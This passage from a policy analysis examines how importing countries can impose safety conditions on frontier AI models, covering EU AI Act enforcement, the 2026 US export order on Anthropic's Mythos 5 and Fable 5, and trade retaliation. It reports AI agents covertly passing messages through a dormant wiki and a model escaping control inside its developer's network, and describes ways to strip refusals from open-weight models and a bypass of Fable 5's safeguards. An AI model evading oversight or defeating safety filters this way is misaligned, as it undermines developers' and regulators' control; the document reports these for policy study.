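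Even if the Commission won, it could not usefully ask OpenAI to withdraw the research model from the EU market, because the model isn't there. The technology lawyer Barry Scannell told MLex that the AI Office's strongest power is the fine, which is nearly right for a model that never leaves the laboratory but wrong for models on sale, since Article 93 provides for their withdrawal. The Commission could also ask a company to reduce a systemic risk after an evaluation, and fine it for refusing.

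### Binding the company instead of the model

An importing country could avoid the dispute over scope by applying its condition to the company. It might forbid a developer to sell any model there unless it keeps all its models contained, including those it uses only internally. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, and an importing country could require the same as a condition of sale.

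Even a small country might have enough leverage for this. In the earlier illustration, a country that provides 1 percent of the developer's revenue is worth €250 million a year in profit. Isolating test machines properly and watching the logs might cost less than that, and the developer would only have to do it once to cover all its markets. But if containment slowed research, and the developer believed a month's delay would lose it the lead over its rivals, it would probably give up the small market instead.

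The larger obstacle is proving what happened. Outside researchers uncovered the RubyGems incident, and another in which OpenAI's agents spent two months using a dormant German-language wiki to pass messages. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had not notified the EU about the wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* later cited the Commission's confirmation that a report existed, but did not give its date. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI filed late. Australia learned of its own breach from the company. Authorities in the developer's home country are better placed because they can subpoena it, as Alabama's attorney general did with OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. An importing jurisdiction can ask the same questions, but the only penalty it can easily impose for silence is to end the company's sales there.

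### Open-weight models after a ban

OpenAI postponed an open-weight model in July 2025 to run more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company could not take the weights back once it had released them, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). Withdrawing such a model can therefore mean only that the developer stops distributing it, websites remove their copies and local cloud companies stop running it.

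Market access conditions may not stop someone planning a crime, who needs only one copy of a model from a file-sharing network. Italy's action against DeepSeek had this limit, and so did other jurisdictions' actions. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, counts investigations in 13 jurisdictions after DeepSeek's chatbot became popular. CEPS wants the EU to put duties on the platforms that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. This would probably work on companies, which want the official version, regular updates and no trouble with their regulator, but it would do less about criminals, who could still get a copy through file sharing.

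A person who has the weights can also strip out the safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish retrained Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model until it refused only about 1 percent of harmful requests, using one graphics processor and less than $200. Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that retraining isn't necessary. They compared models' internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, and found that the difference lay mostly along a single direction. When they edited the weights of 13 open models so that the models could no longer represent that direction, the models largely stopped refusing. Such a change is also far too small for the person who makes it to count as a provider under the Commission's one-third rule.

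A condition on outputs is almost useless for an open-weight model, because someone can modify the model after an evaluator has tested it and post a copy that no longer refuses to help with a weapon. A condition on what the model learns in training lasts longer. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons from models' training data, and the models resisted extensive later attempts to teach them the subject. The models could still use such information when a user supplied it in the request, and they were much smaller than frontier models. A developer can take this precaution only before or during training, so the importer's condition has to exist by then.

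Developers of open models do care about foreign markets. Many also sell a hosted version, and they publish weights partly so that companies will build on them. A European hospital won't choose a model its regulator has banned. DeepSeek changed its privacy terms to get back into South Korea's app stores, and Meta deliberately kept its multimodal models out of Europe. CEPS describes a future in which pressure over reputation and market access gradually leads open-weight developers to release models more responsibly.

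This argument is reasonable for large companies with customers to lose, but misuse requires only one developer that doesn't care. Meta's decision is also a mixed example, since the company kept its models out of Europe instead of changing them. CEPS makes a related point that one closed-model company's restraint works only while nobody else builds the same thing. If open-weight models stay about half a year behind closed ones in hacking ability, a safeguard that an importer obtains for a closed model protects the importer for only about that long, unless open-weight developers accept a similar condition.

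### Private networks, resellers and stolen weights

People can also get round a ban on a model whose weights are secret. Virtual private networks make users appear to be in another country, and many Italians seem to have used them during the ChatGPT block. Resellers also buy access abroad, which is how Chinese customers reach American models whose developers bar them. An importing jurisdiction can prosecute local resellers and check what regulated companies use, so evasion is mostly a problem with individuals and criminals. Theft is worse, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without filters and has no sales for a regulator to restrict. Outsiders can also gain access to a model that its developer shares with only a few selected companies. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reported that Anthropic was looking into possible unauthorised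 access through a contractor, though this involved use of the model, not theft of its weights.

### Which harms stop at the border

A ban protects a country best from harms that occur between a model and its local users. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice or a lender's system treats applicants unfairly, removing the model removes most of the harm, though users who evade the ban remain exposed. A ban protects less well against sexual deepfakes. Indonesia's suspension of Grok stopped most people there from using it to make them, but someone in another country could still have made one of an Indonesian woman and posted it. To address that, Indonesia needs rules for the platforms that show such images.

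Market access conditions give almost no protection against biological weapons, whose effects spread across borders. If 1 percent of the people who would misuse a model live in the importing country, a perfectly enforced sales ban prevents at most 1 percent of the misuse. The ban does slightly more against a local attacker who would have released the pathogen at home. No sales ban can stop a model from escaping control inside its developer's network, as the Medicare breach showed.

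Excluding a model may leave a country less safe from cyberattacks, because foreign attackers keep the model while local defenders lose it. CEPS notes that Anthropic gave companies such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia early access to Mythos so that they could find their own weaknesses first, while the EU's cybersecurity agency spent weeks asking to join. An importer that bans a model for its hacking ability would do better to exempt its own security agency and the companies that run its hospitals, banks and power grid. But the exemption would also have to cover the small software firms whose products those organisations use, which would give a large part of the economy access to the banned model.

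## What happens when a developer or its government withholds a model or retaliates?

When a country excludes a model, its programmers, hospitals and security teams lose a tool they would have chosen, and the developer loses their business. A market access condition is therefore part of a bargain, which the exporting country can also end. In June 2026 the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two most capable models for 18 days, for reasons unrelated to any importing country's rules.

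### How Europe lost models it had not banned

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but kept it off the general market because it was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company gave a preview to roughly 200 organisations, including the US government, through Project Glasswing. The Next Web reported that Mythos had found weaknesses in systems that European banks use every day, but that no European institution could see the findings. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access.

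CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* found it unclear whether the AI Act would cover a model that its developer blocked in the EU but that someone used to hack European systems. The Commission therefore negotiated. In May OpenAI gave it access to a new model, while Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that once the AI Office's powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed".

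Anthropic offered ENISA access after a meeting with the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, an ENISA official confirmed that the agency could not yet use the model because the EU first had to set up suitable security safeguards. The two sides were still working out the terms when Anthropic released two new versions on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, went on general sale.

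Three days later, Anthropic received a US export control directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). The Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. HSF Kramer notes that the United States had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its older models running.

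The government acted because researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, but within a week of the order, more than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts asked the government to lift it, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

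Allied governments got no special treatment. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one, and the Commission had to open talks with the White House about an American company's product (The Next Web, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*, 2026). Regnier said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026).

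ENISA seems to have lost a promise of access, though reports differ. The Next Web lists it among the organisations that the order cut off, but ENISA had no working access in early June and was still due to discuss terms with Anthropic on 18 June. Two companies in the Glasswing programme, Dragos and Cisco, confirmed that they had kept the April preview.

### How access came back

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met President Trump at the G7 summit in France in mid-June, and Trump later said he no longer saw the company as a threat to national security. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, promptly report serious ways around those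 safeguards, and provide computing power for government research.

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

In 18 days, the US government obtained a change to the model's outputs for every user in the world, along with wider testing access for itself. No importing country has managed anything like this, because an importer can close only its own market, while the exporting country can stop sales everywhere. The new filter also shows that users abroad may get safety measures, and extra refusals, that their own governments had no say in.

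ENISA waited until September for access to Mythos 5, three months after Anthropic's offer and five months after the company announced Mythos. The Commission confirmed on 10 September that the agency was testing the model. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that ENISA and Anthropic had negotiated for months over how far the agency could use the model, and that ENISA still had no access to the newer version 5.1. OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of releasing it on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

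By then the Commission had held its enforcement powers for more than five weeks, and 30 members of the European Parliament had written to demand access. The Commission has not said whether any of this persuaded Anthropic. The prospect of a formal demand probably helped, but the Commission never made one, and Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with the company (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). The EU got the model by negotiation, and only after the American government, whose order had blocked the sale, allowed it.

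### Was it a kill switch?

Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, wrote that Washington had for the first time used what some called a "kill switch", the ability to cut foreigners off from American AI. The law professor Christakis disagrees in *The Anthropic episode*, arguing that the order may have reflected a real security concern or a disproportionate response, but that nobody should read it as a deliberate move against Europe or any other ally.

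The evidence favours Christakis on motive. The order followed a specific report about safeguards and covered all foreigners alike, and the government withdrew it once Anthropic had changed the filter. But an importer planning its supply has to consider what the exporting government can do, whatever its motive. A bank in Frankfurt that had built a product on Fable 5 still lost access to the model that Friday night. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, has sued the US government over the order, saying that its Canadian teams' loss of access significantly harmed its business.

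The order also creates a problem for any importer that wants to test models itself. Suppose Kenya requires developers to let its laboratory examine a version of each model that doesn't refuse requests. The US government could treat that as an export and forbid it, and a developer willing to comply would then have to break one country's law or leave the Kenyan market. Sending Kenyan testers to California wouldn't help, because the June order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Kenya would have to waive its test or do without the model. A regulator could lower this risk by accepting tests through an ordinary customer account where those are good enough, since the exporting government already allows that kind of access.

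### Tariffs aimed at digital rules

The US government can also retaliate against a country's other exports. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of foreign taxes on digital services, and the White House said it would also examine the EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act (Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025)). The usual tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative investigate foreign practices it considers unfair and respond with tariffs or other restrictions without waiting for a WTO ruling.

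In December 2025, eleven days after the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. It named SAP, DHL and Mistral among the possible targets, according to TTNews. Mistral's inclusion is awkward for Europe because it is the model developer European countries would most likely turn to if they lost American models.

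The pressure grew in 2026. In April, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told Congress that he hoped to see "outcomes" on digital regulation from South Korea, Australia and the EU (The Korea Times, 2026). In June, Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on EU countries that planned new digital services taxes (Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). On 24 July, he announced a trade investigation of the EU, accusing it of "robbing" American companies through fines (CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026)).

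The newest tariff proposals have a different basis. In November 2026 the Trade Representative proposed action against 14 economies, including the EU, on the ground that they have too much manufacturing capacity (USTR (2026)). Digital rules may still come up when a government negotiates to lower those tariffs.

Canada is the clearest case of a government giving in to US pressure. It had passed a 3 percent tax on large technology companies' digital revenue, with first payments due on 30 June 2025. Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on 27 June, and two days later Canada announced that it would repeal the tax so that talks could resume. India dropped its levy on online advertising in spring 2025 while negotiating with Washington, so US pressure may also explain that decision, though the evidence is weaker. But Britain signed a trade deal with Washington in May 2025 and kept its digital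 services tax.

Other governments have made promises about future rules. South Korea's trade deal commits it not to discriminate against American companies in its digital services policy, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that wants tougher action against foreign digital rules. A neutral safety test shouldn't breach this promise, though an American developer could argue that a threshold only foreign models reach is discriminatory. The agreement Malaysia signed in October 2025 is more specific and bars it from making American companies hand over source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business. A laboratory's request for model weights might well breach such a clause.

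The EU has conceded less. In an August 2025 joint statement with the United States, it promised not to introduce fees charging large online services for network use, which it had not adopted. It kept both of its platform laws and continued to fine companies under them. Its fines on large technology companies passed $7 billion over two years, according to The Next Web's *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*. However, the Commission began talks with Washington about the Digital Markets Act in 2026, and Greer said these talks were happening "really for the first time ever" (ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026)).

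It is harder to say whether American pressure weakened the AI Act. The delay to the high-risk rules had other causes too, and the EU did not postpone the duties on frontier models, which matter most to American developers. Pressure could still have made the Commission slower to open formal proceedings, which would not show in the text of the law.

On this record, threats work best on a smaller economy that sells much of its output to the United States and has a single measure it can drop. That describes many importing countries. The Grok suspensions in Indonesia and Malaysia don't seem to have brought a trade penalty, perhaps because they were short and concerned sexual images that few politicians would defend. A lasting exclusion of a leading American model would be more likely to draw a threat.

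### Who needs whom more

Leicht argues that middle powers need access to frontier models, even if slightly weaker ones are cheap and good. Firms with worse AI may lose to foreign rivals in markets where small advantages decide who wins. Governments may struggle to process the filings, legal challenges and fake media that other people's AI produces. Attackers will have models close to the frontier, through theft or open-weight releases, so defenders need models at least as good. Leicht admits that these harms are uncertain, but thinks they are likely enough that a responsible government shouldn't give up access. If a deal fails, the middle power loses the most, though the exporter also loses sales.

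Leicht separates three levels of risk for an importer, and the remedy depends on which of them a government fears:

- An importer may be gouged, when a supplier raises prices or stops offering its best version. The remedy is to be able to switch, by building software and data centres that work with several developers' models.
- Its supply may be pinched. Serving a model takes computing power that the developer could use for something else, so it may serve its home market or its own training runs first. Nobody can stockpile AI as they can oil, but an importer can spread its demand over data centres in several countries.
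- It may be cut off altogether. Leicht calls this a "nuclear option" that would damage the exporter's credibility for a long time, and suggests keeping secure local infrastructure for national security and a weaker allied developer, such as Mistral, in reserve.

The June order was a cut-off, though a mild one, since it lasted 18 days and left the older models running. It came about more easily than Leicht's description suggests. A single letter about a security flaw was enough, and no government had set out to punish anyone. Switching suppliers would have helped in June, because OpenAI's models were still available, but it would not protect against an order that covered every American developer.

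Pinching also weakens an importer's threat to exclude a model, a point Leicht doesn't discuss. In the example from the discussion of the Brussels effect, a country that provides 1 percent of a developer's revenue brings it €250 million a year in profit, and complying with that country's output filter costs €35 million, so the developer complies. But if the developer is short of computing power, it can sell other customers the capacity that the country's users would have used. If it recovers 90 percent of the profit that way, leaving costs it €25 million, and it would rather leave than build the filter. Importers therefore have more leverage when developers have spare capacity than when chips are scarce.

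### Foreign revenue, Chinese models and chip tools

Importers have some leverage because together they matter a great deal to developers, who can lobby Washington on their behalf. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80 percent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States. Consumer use isn't revenue, but no company planning to grow would willingly give up most of its users. This leverage didn't stop the June order, though it was presumably one reason Anthropic worked so hard to have the order lifted, which it achieved by doing what the US government wanted.

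An importer probably gains more bargaining power from having a rival supplier than from the size of its market. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 1 percent country's users gain €1.5 billion a year from the model beyond what they pay for it. Without a substitute, exclusion costs the country six times the €250 million it costs the developer. If a rival's model gives users 90 percent of the same benefit, exclusion costs the country only €150 million, and the developer has more reason to give way.

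Chinese open-weight models are the obvious alternative if Washington cuts off every American supplier. The German Marshall Fund cites reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, although they are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. An importer that has downloaded the weights can keep using them whatever Beijing or Washington decides. Leicht is more doubtful about relying on Chinese models, because they raise security questions and because Chinese companies may stop publishing their best ones once other countries depend on them.

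An importer that shuts out an American model for failing a safety test and tells its firms to use a Chinese open-weight model instead may end up with a less safe one, because anybody can remove an open model's safeguards. Threatening to switch makes sense only if the replacement would pass the same test. Open-weight models work better as insurance against a cut-off than as a way to enforce a standard.

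Some importers also control things that American developers need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and Germany, Japan and South Korea supply other essential parts and equipment. The German Marshall Fund argues that no export control regime for frontier AI can work without these countries. It wants a transatlantic working group to settle disputes like the one in June before they cause more friction.

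Withholding chip tools would be a clumsy way to defend a safety condition. A ban on new machines would take a long time to slow an AI developer, because existing factories would keep producing, and it would hurt ASML and chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea first. ASML's machines also contain American components, so the United States could retaliate directly. The Netherlands might plausibly threaten a ban if the United States cut off all Dutch access to American AI, but nobody would believe the threat in a dispute over how a developer documents its tests. Most importing countries, such as Kenya, have no such input to withhold.

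### When a threat to exclude a model is credible

A developer deciding whether to comply will consider what the importing country would do if it refused. A threat to exclude the model is credible if, after a refusal, the country would be better off carrying it out than backing down. Indonesia's suspension of Grok met this condition because it stopped most of the local abuse and left Indonesians with plenty of other chatbots. A single country that threatens to exclude a model because it could help someone build a biological weapon is in a much weaker position. The developer can foresee that the country would lose the model's other uses and gain almost no protection.

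Refusing a new version of a model costs a country less than withdrawing one that firms have built products on, because the country loses only the difference between the new version and the old one. If a new version adds a tenth to the €1.5 billion benefit, keeping it out for three months costs the country about €37.5 million. Losing all of the developer's models for the same period would cost ten times that. European users have already put up with delayed releases without much visible harm. Requiring approval before release makes the threat of exclusion more credible, both because refusal costs less than withdrawal and because the model stays off the market until an official approves it. Under the AI Act, a model stays on the market unless an official acts.

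But a threat that an importer can carry out with little harm to itself may also do little harm to the developer. If customers stay on the developer's previous model, it keeps most of its revenue while it waits. The refusal hurts only when a competitor has met the condition and is selling its newest model. Importers therefore gain a lot from the first developer that complies, and should make it easy for one to do so. OpenAI's quick agreement with ENISA may have put some of this pressure on Anthropic, although no one has shown that it did. Competition between developers doesn't stop the exporting government from forbidding all of its developers to comply at once.
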